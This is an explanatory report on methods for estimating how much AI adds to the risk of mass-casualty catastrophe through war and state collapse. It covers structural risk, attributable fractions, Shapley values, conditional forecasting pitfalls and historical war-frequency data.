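# Estimating the catastrophic risk AI adds through war and state breakdown

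## What is being estimated, and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence could make wars, misread crises or the collapse of governments more likely, and deadlier once they begin. It could therefore contribute to a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills at least 10 million people, even if no AI system pursues goals of its own. Analysts try to estimate this contribution by asking how much more likely a catastrophe is with AI than in an otherwise similar world without it. Their work draws on conflict forecasting, studies of nuclear risk, and newer research on how AI affects armies, governments and public debate.

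Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours dispute a border. Each buys AI software that sifts satellite and radar data and delivers a warning within seconds. Each government knows the other can now act just as fast, so leaders who would once have waited for a second source feel they have only a few minutes to judge a warning. A patrol strays over the border, soldiers die, and both armies move missiles out of their bases as a precaution. The software reports the movement. One leader, with no time to find out whether it means an attack, fires first, and the other side retaliates with its remaining weapons. Millions of people die, even though the software worked correctly and had no goal of causing harm.

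The chain is invented, but parts of it have precedents. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that Chinese and Indian soldiers fought deadly skirmishes on their border in 2020–21. It also describes how an American U-2 reconnaissance pilot made a navigation error near the North Pole on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it, but the pilot turned back before the fighters met. As for the software, 80,000 Hours thinks militaries may come under pressure to build AI into nuclear command and control so that they can process data and decide faster.

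AI's part in the border war is small, so it is hard to measure. The dispute, the missiles and the leader's fear would exist without AI, and the war might have happened anyway.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Much of the discussion of harm from AI divides it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm. Direct misalignment, where AI systems cause a catastrophe by acting on goals their developers did not intend, is an extreme kind of accident. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with an AI model's help is misusing the model. The border war fits neither category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a structural perspective for such cases in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected that the usual division covers only the last step of a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed,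 when the chain is often much longer.

Their example is the First World War. One prominent account holds that Europe's railways helped cause it. In this account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and states that were mostly acting defensively, and were unsure of each other, ended up in a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

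The perspectives also differ in what one would change to prevent the harm. Someone worried about misuse would work on a malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents would want a more careful engineer. Someone who takes the structural perspective suspects that changing any one person would leave the risk about the same, because others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope is so steep than what set the snow off. Removing one trigger, such as the lost patrol, may therefore lower the probability of war by much less than the number of wars with that trigger would suggest.

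Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers did this because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

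So the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, concludes that structure is a way of looking at any risk, and that it makes sense to ask how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, but not what proportion of AI risk is "structural". The risks this report covers are what the post calls "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, which are harms whose immediate cause may have nothing to do with AI, such as a nuclear war that AI made more likely.

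### Deterrence and second strike

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, analysts had worked out this kind of effect most clearly for nuclear war. A state deters an attack when it convinces a rival that retaliation would harm the rival more than the attack could benefit it. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect that ability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them around on land, and building command systems that can survive long enough to send an order. While both sides have it, neither gains much by shooting first, and a leader who receives an alarming report can wait without losing the ability to retaliate.

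Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might make nuclear arsenals less secure. Better collection and processing of data could let a state track, and perhaps destroy, missiles, submarines and command systems that used to be safe. A state that fears for its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive and even if it is wrong to think its arsenal is vulnerable. AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system were used in the fighting. They see a similar pattern in cyber operations. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis and to escalate quickly during one. They wrote that it "remains to be seen" how plausible the nuclear scenario is.

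### Risks and risk factors

A great-power war would be terrible in itself and would also make other disasters more likely. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, distinguishes existential risks from risk factors in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). An existential risk is a threat, such as an asteroid or an engineered pandemic, that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential. A risk factor, such as great-power war, makes catastrophe from other causes more likely. To measure a risk factor, Ord imagines ruling it out for the coming century and asks how far total existential risk would fall. The approach comes from global health, where researchers count deaths by disease but can also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked.

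Great-power war is the standard example of a risk factor because it increases many other dangers. It gives states reasons to build and use nuclear or biological weapons, and it wrecks the cooperation they would need to address other threats. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of existential risk this century.

Tension between countries can be a risk factor even without a war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but 80,000 Hours describes the dangers their rivalry created. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide rose from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for years after signing the 1972 convention against them. False alarms were also more dangerous because officials were more likely to interpret them as hostile. 80,000 Hours also expects rivalry over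 AI to tempt countries into neglecting safety, which would add to the risk from direct misalignment. An estimate that includes this effect under both war and misalignment counts it twice.

The shares of different risk factors need not add up to one, even when they are calculated carefully. Suppose the border war would not have happened without the software. It would not have happened without the dispute either, so each factor accounts for the whole loss and their shares add up to two. Ord makes the same point to Wiblin and colleagues when he says that pressing one button changes how much the next one can do.

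He is also wary of stories in which several things go wrong together. If two independent events each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. The combination matters only if the events are correlated or the factor acts on a risk that is already large. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, adds that people may find a story more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make it less likely. This objection applies to every indirect pathway from AI to catastrophe, since each has several steps. But the steps are rarely independent, which partly answers the objection. For example, a border clash makes it far more likely that armies will move missiles, so multiplying the everyday probabilities of the two would greatly underestimate the chance of both.

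Ord also worries that in practice the concept could scatter effort too widely, because almost anything people already care about, such as better education, affects existential risk to some degree. Knowing which factors are large would remedy this.

### A map from present-day AI to known hazards

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied the idea to AI. They considered only systems that existed or that developers had a clear path to building, not human-level machines. Their diagram links AI to known sources of existential risk through political and social effects, and each link stands for a kind of event or process.

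| Link | Where it starts | What it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Risk from unaligned advanced AI; diversion of resources from other dangers |
| Great-power war | Relations between states | Nuclear risk; biological risk |
| Malicious use | AI directly | Biological risk; disinformation on social media |
| Changed collective behaviour | Social media | Political decision-making; pandemics; climate change |
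| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and corporations | Political decision-making |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Risk of a lasting repressive regime |
| Carbon emissions from training | AI directly | Climate change |

On the route to nuclear war, governments come to see AI as decisive for their power and start to race. The race sharpens rivalry, and if it turns military, it raises the chance that one side uses nuclear weapons first. Smoke from burning cities could then cause a nuclear winter, with famine far from the fighting. In the diagram, cybersecurity affects the risk only through relations between states. On the slower information route, recommendation algorithms promote angry and divisive material, voters polarise, their representatives stop compromising, and legislatures fail to pass measures against obvious dangers. Public distrust also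 weakens responses that depend on ordinary people's cooperation, such as vaccination and quarantine in a pandemic.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively identify relations between states as the most important topic for further research, because tensions there bear on five of the six sources of risk. But the number of links is a weak guide to importance, since five links that each add one chance in a million matter less than a single link that adds one in a thousand. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen concede that any such ranking depends on magnitudes they do not have and is "speculative at best".

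The map also omits, by design, most of the ways in which AI might reduce risk, so all the arrows point towards harm. None of the links runs through civil war, a coup or state collapse; domestic trouble appears as poor decision-making or repression. The map predates ChatGPT, and its account of information is mainly about social media feeds and treats deepfakes as a future problem.

More recently, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes geopolitical risk from AI as unintentional, non-linear and second-order, meaning that the harm comes from the race to develop AI and not from what the systems do when people use them. In Chin's pathway, an AI race heightens tension, which leads to war. Chin writes that anything could set off the war, so a forecaster cannot estimate this risk by listing triggers and adding up their probabilities. Chin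 concludes that the useful precautions lie more in managing relations between states than in how companies build AI.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is the familiar one, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover.

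The paper's example, set in 2040, is called "perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people don't cooperate in the recovery because they no longer believe official sources. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

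Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes in three ways. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single superintelligence, while an accumulative one comes from many AI systems that each cause local trouble. The superintelligence reaches every part of society, while the local troubles spread along particular connections, for example from markets to politics. The decisive process accelerates in one direction from the start, while the accumulative one allows partial recoveries as conditions worsen.

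War comes late in this scenario, as a result of breakdown, whereas in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map it comes earlier and is a cause of what follows. Both orders are possible, so it is risky to estimate war and state breakdown separately and then add the results. The border war does not fit neatly under either hypothesis. It is as abrupt as a takeover by a superintelligence, but people carry it out, and it follows a slow, steady shortening of the time they have to think.

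Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a health crisis in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good argument that shocks now spread fast and far, but a much weaker one that the damage would be permanent, and the world did recover from COVID-19. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh accepts that the complexity is real but answers that monitoring and simulation could find the warning signs. Perhaps they could, but Kasirzadeh doesn't specify the critical thresholds, and without them it is hard to say how close any society is to one.

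All of this gives an estimator a list of links, such as the one from an AI race to great-power tension, but no estimate of how strong they are. Chin states that the paper assigns no probabilities or severities. To quantify even one link, an analyst needs to know how likely the war or collapse would be without AI, how far and in which direction AI shifts that probability, and how often such an event grows into a catastrophe.

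### How large is a catastrophe?

Earlier work has also used the 10-million-death threshold. According to Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* classed events as global catastrophes if they caused at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts and forecasters about nuclear catastrophe by 2045, using the same number of deaths but requiring that nuclear weapons cause them. A later article on the Belfer Center's site, also based on a forecasting survey, defines large-scale nuclear war in the same way.

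Other writers use different thresholds. Chin gives "several million fatalities" as an example of a catastrophe, and also counts severe disruption of the social and political order. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that the Global Challenges Foundation sets its threshold at 10% of the world's population. Today that means more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, roughly 3% of those then alive, so it meets the 10-million threshold but not the Foundation's.

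An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so the number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether an event is one. A war that killed 100 million people would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt within a few generations. A repressive regime might kill far fewer than 10 million and still count, if AI surveillance made it impossible to overthrow.

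## How to calculate the share of risk that AI adds

The simplest calculation multiplies p, the probability that at least one great-power war starts in the next 25 years, by s, the probability that such a war becomes a catastrophe. The result, p × s, is the risk of catastrophe from great-power war, if we ignore the small chance of a second war. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks risk down in a similar way. It multiplies how often someone sets off a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm results, with each number estimated first without AI and then with it.

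Write p₀ and s₀ for the world without AI, and p₁ and s₁ for the world with it. AI adds p₁s₁ − p₀s₀ to the risk. To see where the addition comes from, let Δp be the change in p and Δs the change in s, so that p₁s₁ = (p₀ + Δp)(s₀ + Δs). Multiplying this out and subtracting the baseline p₀s₀ leaves three terms:

added risk = Δp·s₀ + p₀·Δs + Δp·Δs

The frequency effect, Δp·s₀, is the risk from the extra wars AI causes, assuming each is only as likely to become a catastrophe as a war without AI. The severity effect, p₀·Δs, is the risk AI adds by making wars that would have happened anyway more likely to become catastrophes. The interaction, Δp·Δs, is the further risk added because AI also makes the extra wars more likely to become catastrophes.

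Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI raises p from 10% to 13% and s from 5% to 8%.

| Part of the risk | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% × 5% | 0.50 |
| Frequency effect | 3% × 5% | 0.15 |
| Severity effect | 10% × 3% | 0.30 |
| Interaction | 3% × 3% | 0.09 |
| Total with AI | 13% × 8% | 1.04 |

In this example, AI adds 0.54 percentage points of risk. Both probabilities rise by three points, but severity contributes twice as much as frequency because the rise is a 60% increase on severity's starting value of 5% and a 30% increase on frequency's 10%. A small rise in a small probability can therefore have a large effect on the total risk.

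The terms can also be negative. If AI made war less likely, cutting p from 10% to 8%, but still raised s to 8%, the risk of catastrophe would increase to 0.64%. The frequency effect would be −0.10 points, the severity effect +0.30 and the interaction −0.06.

Nobody knows p and s exactly, and multiplying a best guess for one by a best guess for the other can mislead. An analyst might give even odds to two possibilities, that AI has no effect or that it raises p to 16% and s to 11%. The averages are 13% and 8%, as before, but the average risk is 1.13% rather than the 1.04% obtained by multiplying them, because the high values occur together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Without it, the analyst has to consider how each pair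 of parameters might be correlated, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten in a model with five parameters to 45 in a model with ten.

### Relative risk and the attributable fraction

Dividing one risk by the other gives the relative risk, or RR. In the example it is 1.04 / 0.50, or 2.08, so catastrophe is about twice as likely with AI as without. The attributable fraction is the share of the risk that would disappear without AI. That is 0.54 / 1.04, or 52%. Dividing the top and bottom by the baseline risk gives the general formula:

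attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Epidemiologists usually also need to know the share of patients who were exposed, because only some people smoke or work with pesticides. For example, *Population fraction of Parkinson's disease attributable to preventable risk factors* multiplies that share by 1 − 1/RR, which is the same formula written differently. In a world with AI, every war is exposed to AI, so the share is one.

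In the example, AI increases the risk by 108% but accounts for 52% of the resulting risk. These percentages are easy to confuse because they have different denominators. The 52% share also doesn't measure how large the risk is, since it would be the same if the risk rose from 0.50 to 1.04 in a million. Nor can it be used to determine whether AI caused a particular war.

Some biosecurity estimates already take this form. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models what would happen if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The relative risk is about 6.7 and the attributable fraction 85%, but the absolute increase is only 0.85 percentage points a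 year.

### When several causes share a catastrophe

The same method can measure the share of risk that AI adds through a single mechanism, but these shares don't sum to AI's total share. In the example, removing only AI's effect on the frequency of war returns p to 10% and leaves s at 8%, so the risk falls from 1.04% to 0.80%, a drop of 23%. Removing only the effect on severity lowers the risk to 0.65%, a drop of 38%. The two drops sum to 61%, but removing both effects together lowers the risk by only 52%. The sum is higher because both drops include the 0.09 percentage points of interaction, which disappear when either effect is removed.

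Medical researchers often face this problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* lists published fractions for deaths from oesophageal cancer: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. They sum to 115.8%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives a sum of almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease. The sums can exceed 100% because a death that needed both smoking and drinking counts in full towards each, just as the border war counted in full towards both the software and the dispute.

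If the causes act independently and multiply one another's effects, we can combine their fractions by subtracting each from one, multiplying the results, and subtracting the product from one. For oesophageal cancer, this attributes about 75% of deaths to the combined causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* also separates the 75% into 42 percentage points for the factors acting alone and about 33 for their interactions.

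For war, this means that AI could have an attributable fraction of 52% while territorial disputes have one of 70% and nuclear weapons have one close to 100%. It would therefore be wrong to subtract AI's 52% from 100% and conclude that everything else accounts for 48%.

An analyst who wants shares that add up, for instance to rank mechanisms, can use Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. To apply them to risk, the analyst removes the causes one at a time in every possible order, records how far the risk falls at each step, and averages the falls for each cause.

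| Order of removal | Fall due to frequency | Fall due to severity |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, then severity | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Severity, then frequency | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.195 | 0.345 |

The averages add up to 0.54. With two causes, the method splits the interaction equally, giving 0.045 points to each. Three causes have six possible orders and ten have more than three million, so the work grows quickly as causes are added. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, used the same averaging to divide cardiovascular disease among its risk factors.

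Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and a Shapley value isn't a forecast of what a policy would achieve. A treaty that removed only AI's effect on the frequency of war would cut the risk by 0.24 points, not the Shapley value of 0.195.

The method also treats causes as if none led to another. If AI worsens rivalry between states and the rivalry then leads to war, averaging over all orders attributes some of AI's contribution to rivalry. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) divides the total according to the order in which the causes act. This suits such a chain better, provided the analyst knows the order. But rivalry also drives states to build AI, so the order is partly the analyst's choice.

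Jackson and colleagues suggest a more modest use for Shapley values, as a check on a model. If the ranking of the variables stays the same when different experts supply the inputs, the model is at least coherent, though it may still be wrong about the world.

### What would the world look like without AI?

Every figure so far depends on p₀ and s₀, which nobody can observe, so an analyst has to choose what "without AI" means. The table, which uses invented numbers, keeps the risk with AI at 1.04% and compares it with the risk under three definitions of "without AI".

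| Comparison world | p | s | Risk | Added by AI | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 10% | 5% | 0.50% | 0.54 points | 52% |
| AI frozen at today's level | 11% | 6% | 0.66% | 0.38 points | 37% |
| Slower deployment | 12% | 7% | 0.84% | 0.20 points | 19% |

Three analysts could therefore agree completely about the future and still report that AI accounts for 52%, 37% or 19% of the risk.

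Comparing the actual world with one without AI gives the fullest account of AI's effects, but such a world is hard to imagine in detail. It would have no image recognition in drones, no recommendation systems on social media, and no contest between the United States and China over advanced chips. States would presumably have spent the money and effort they put into AI on something else, perhaps other weapons.

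Freezing AI at today's level is easier, since forecasters know today's world. It suits decisions about future systems, but it counts any harm AI already does as part of the baseline. Slower deployment is closest to what governments could bring about, but the analyst must specify who slows down. Leaders may gain time to adapt if every great power does, but if only one does, its rivals may pull ahead, which could itself make war more likely.

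AI companies have made the same choice in different ways when assessing their models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, but compares a model's contribution to AI research with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. Some companies compare themselves with their rivals. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

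An analyst who updates the baseline with each new generation of AI can miss most of the risk that AI adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may then look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the rise from 0.50% to 1.04% came in six equal steps, each from a new generation of military AI. Each step would add 0.09 percentage points, and an analyst who compared the last generation with the one before would attribute about 9% of the risk to it. That figure is correct for the last generation, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share added by AI as a whole.

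Research on climate and war is the closest precedent, and it has the same ambiguity. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 leading scholars for six to eight hours each, then brought them together for two days. The scholars' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They considered poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and recent fighting far more important.

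In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, Hulme praises the method but objects that "climate" here covers natural droughts and heatwaves as well as human-caused warming. A world without warming would still have droughts, so the estimates don't show how much conflict lower emissions would have prevented. An estimate of "the effect of AI" can similarly mix up the effect of AI in general with the effect of further AI that people could still decide not to build. Even the 20% isn't an attributable fraction, because a conflict that climate "influenced" might well have happened without it.

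To make the comparison more definite for future warming, Mach and colleagues asked the scholars to imagine today's societies in a hotter climate. The scholars estimated a 13% probability that warming of about 2°C would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% probability for about 4°C. One could likewise ask experts to imagine today's states and rivalries with more capable AI. They could answer, but the question excludes any effect AI has by changing how rich or well governed those states are.

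Historical data are of limited help in estimating the risk of war without AI. Murray and colleagues build their baselines for cybercrime from past incidents and case studies. To test the process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer, and cybercrime offers many incidents to compare. Great-power wars are rare, and past ones happened under conditions that differed from today's in more than the absence of AI. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, and much of AI's influence on war is probably of that kind.

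The problem gets worse over time. Jackson and colleagues point out that data on attacks carried out without AI will become scarce as AI spreads into ordinary operations in ways that are hard to see. For a cyberattack, researchers can still recruit volunteers and give only half of them an AI model, but they can't run that experiment on a nuclear crisis.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

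Since nobody can observe the comparison world, analysts often ask forecasters about it, for example how likely a great-power war is by 2050 if militaries adopt AI quickly, and how likely if they adopt it slowly. The difference between the two answers includes the effect of anything else that distinguishes worlds with fast adoption from worlds with slow adoption, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI alone.

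Suppose relations between the great powers will turn out either tense or calm, with even odds. In a tense world, militaries adopt AI quickly with 80% probability and war comes with 20% probability. In a calm world, the figures are 20% and 5%. Suppose also that AI has no effect on war whatsoever. A forecaster who learns that adoption was fast should infer that the world is probably tense:

probability of war given fast adoption = 80% × 20% + 20% × 5% = 17%

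probability of war given slow adoption = 20% × 20% + 80% × 5% = 8%

Both forecasts are correct, but treating the difference between them as the effect of fast adoption would give a relative risk of 2.1 and an attributable fraction of 53%. The true fraction is zero, because if an outside authority imposed fast or slow adoption regardless of how tense the world was, the probability of war would be 12.5% in either case. Statisticians write this kind of probability with a "do", as in P(war | do(fast adoption)), to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(war | fast adoption).

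A hidden common cause can also make the forecasts understate the risk AI adds. If stable, well-run states adopt AI fastest, they may fight less than other states even though AI makes each of them somewhat more likely to fight.

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a post by the blogger dynomight, gives a real example from 2022. On a site where people bet on future events, the odds implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. The obvious explanation is that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes, and dynomight thinks this is probably right. But the gap could also arise because a declaration would have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than they seemed, and more likely to take other dangerous steps.

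The problem affects AI forecasts too. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If AI caused the whole difference, the attributable fraction would be 80%. But other factors may cause some of it, because a world with such models may also have better and cheaper laboratory tools.

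dynomight goes through several remedies. Randomising the decision always works, because a coin toss has no connection with how tense the world is, though dynomight hopes NATO won't try it. Asking about events well after the condition rules out the possibility that war caused the adoption of AI, but not that something else caused both. One can also ask separate questions for each state of the world. In the example above, forecasters would give a 20% chance of war in a tense world whether adoption was fast or slow, and the false effect would vanish.

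The last approach seems the most practical for AI and war, though dynomight dislikes it. It works only if the questions cover every important common cause and leave out anything AI causes. If AI helps make the world tense, comparing only tense worlds removes part of the effect being measured. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) proves that the difference between two predictions equals an average causal effect under certain conditions. An analyst can argue that these conditions hold in global politics but can hardly test them.

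An analyst can instead ask forecasters directly about an intervention, such as how likely war would be if a treaty halved the pace of military AI and nothing else changed at first. This is the right question, but nobody can ever check most of the answers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains that a conditional forecast includes predictions for conditions that never occur, and no observation can show whether those predictions were correct. For example, if adoption turns out to be fast, the forecast for slow adoption stays untested. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is some evidence, though indirect, that their answer to this one can be trusted.

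### From annual to cumulative risk

Published estimates cover different periods, so an analyst has to convert them before comparing or multiplying them. Let h be the annual hazard, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years at the same hazard is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative probability is therefore:

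P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A hazard of 0.5% a year gives a risk of 11.8% over 25 years, close to the 12.5% from simple multiplication. Over long periods, multiplication can give a figure that is far too high. For example, a hazard of 1% a year gives a risk of 63% over a century, not 100%.

The reverse conversion is h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The 10% and 13% in the example correspond to annual hazards of about 0.42% and 0.56%.

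AI's effect will probably change as systems improve and armies adopt them, so a constant hazard is a doubtful assumption. If the hazard changes, the chance of avoiding war over a whole period is the product of the chances of getting through each year. Forecasts for several dates show some of how the hazard changes. Suppose forecasters give a 2% chance of war within five years and 13% within 25. The implied hazard is 0.40% a year for the first five years. A world that gets through those years has a 0.87 / 0.98 chance of getting through the remaining 20, which implies a hazard of 0.59% a year.

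*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies this kind of conversion to forecasts of pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, and domain experts both implicitly expected the annual risk from engineered pathogens to be higher in 2030–2050 than before 2030, and to decline after 2050. A single probability for the century would not have shown this rise and decline.

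AI's share also depends on the period chosen. If AI doubles the annual hazard from 0.5% to 1%, the attributable fraction for a single year is 50%. Over a century, the cumulative probability rises from 39% to 63%, and the fraction is 38%, because many of the wars AI would cause occur in worlds that would have had a war at some point anyway.

When the annual hazard of war is uncertain, averaging the possible hazards first overstates the chance of war over a century. Someone who gives even odds to 0.1% and 0.9% a year has an average hazard of 0.5%, which would mean a 39% chance of war in a century. Calculating the century probability for each hazard separately gives 9.5% and 59.5%, which average 34.5%. The lower figure is correct because each peaceful decade would be evidence that the true hazard is the low one.

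## How often great powers go to war

The worked example used an invented figure, a 10% chance of a great-power war in 25 years without AI. To estimate this chance from evidence, analysts start with how often wars broke out before this century, when AI played almost no part in them. But great powers have fought each other only about twice a century, too rarely to give a reliable rate. Most analysts therefore study wars between states of any size and estimate how often one becomes very large.

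### Fitting a curve to 95 wars

The usual source is the Correlates of War, a dataset that lists wars since 1816 and the battle deaths in each. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses it to test two claims that the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson made in the 1940s. Richardson thought that wars break out at random, with the same chance of a new one every year, and that their sizes follow a power law, which means that small wars are common and enormous ones are rare, but not so rare that they can be ignored. Clauset writes that if American heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order could easily go a long time without meeting a giant and conclude that there were none.

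Clauset's sample consists of the 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He leaves out civil wars, which have different causes and are usually smaller. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. For those wars:

probability of at least x battle deaths = (x / 7,061)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α sets how quickly wars become rarer as their death tolls rise, and Clauset's best estimate is 1.53 ± 0.07. At that value, about 30% of the wars that kill 10,000 people go on to kill 100,000, and about 30% of those kill a million. To check the fit, he generated artificial datasets from a true power law, and 78% of them matched the curve less well than the real wars did.

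A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps ranging from zero to 18 years. This is roughly what one would expect if the chance of a new war were the same every year. The fit is weaker than the one for war sizes, but not weak enough to reject a constant yearly chance.

Clauset then combined the two parts to simulate history. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from those of the 95 real wars. He counted the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, ten of them after 1913, and only five from 1940 to 2003. The quiet of the later period could be due to chance, since 62% of the simulated histories contain a stretch at least as long and as quiet, even though war sizes are drawn from the same set throughout. On this model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second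 World War is 43% in any century.

To estimate how long the postwar quiet would have to last before it was good evidence of a lasting change, Clauset ran the simulation forward from 2003 and compared it with a world that kept to the postwar pace of one large war every 12.8 years. It took about 100 years for 95% of the simulated histories to contain more large wars than that world. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. The original 2018 paper gave a range of 100 to 140 years, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Clauset told Nautilus that a model with information on who fought, where and why might shorten the wait somewhat.

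These figures count only battle deaths, which made up 16.6 million of the roughly 66 million deaths in the Second World War. If other wars had the same ratio, a war with about 2.5 million battle deaths would be a catastrophe in the sense used here. The fitted curve implies such a war about every 80 years, and the 181-year record contains two, the world wars.

### Luck or a real change?

Scholars call the period since 1945 the Long Peace, because the great powers have mostly avoided fighting each other directly. Their last large-scale fighting was in Korea, between American and Chinese troops, and it ended in 1953. If the chance of a great-power war were 2% a year, the chance of none in the 73 years since then would be 0.98^73, or about 23%. A peace this long would therefore take some luck, but not a lot. *The Long Peace*, an article from 2003, similarly found that peaceful spells as long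 as the first 42 years of this one occurred slightly more than 30% of the time over some 18 decades.

In a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied conflicts across the common era, concentrating on those with more than 50,000 deaths and allowing for errors in old casualty figures. They found that the time since the last huge conflict does not help predict when the next will come, and they found no evidence that the risk has fallen. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tried many definitions of a decline in war and found no long-term decline under any of them, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University. He also found that a small war is as likely as ever to become a very big one. He calculated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13% chance that one of the wars in the next 100 years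 will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle.

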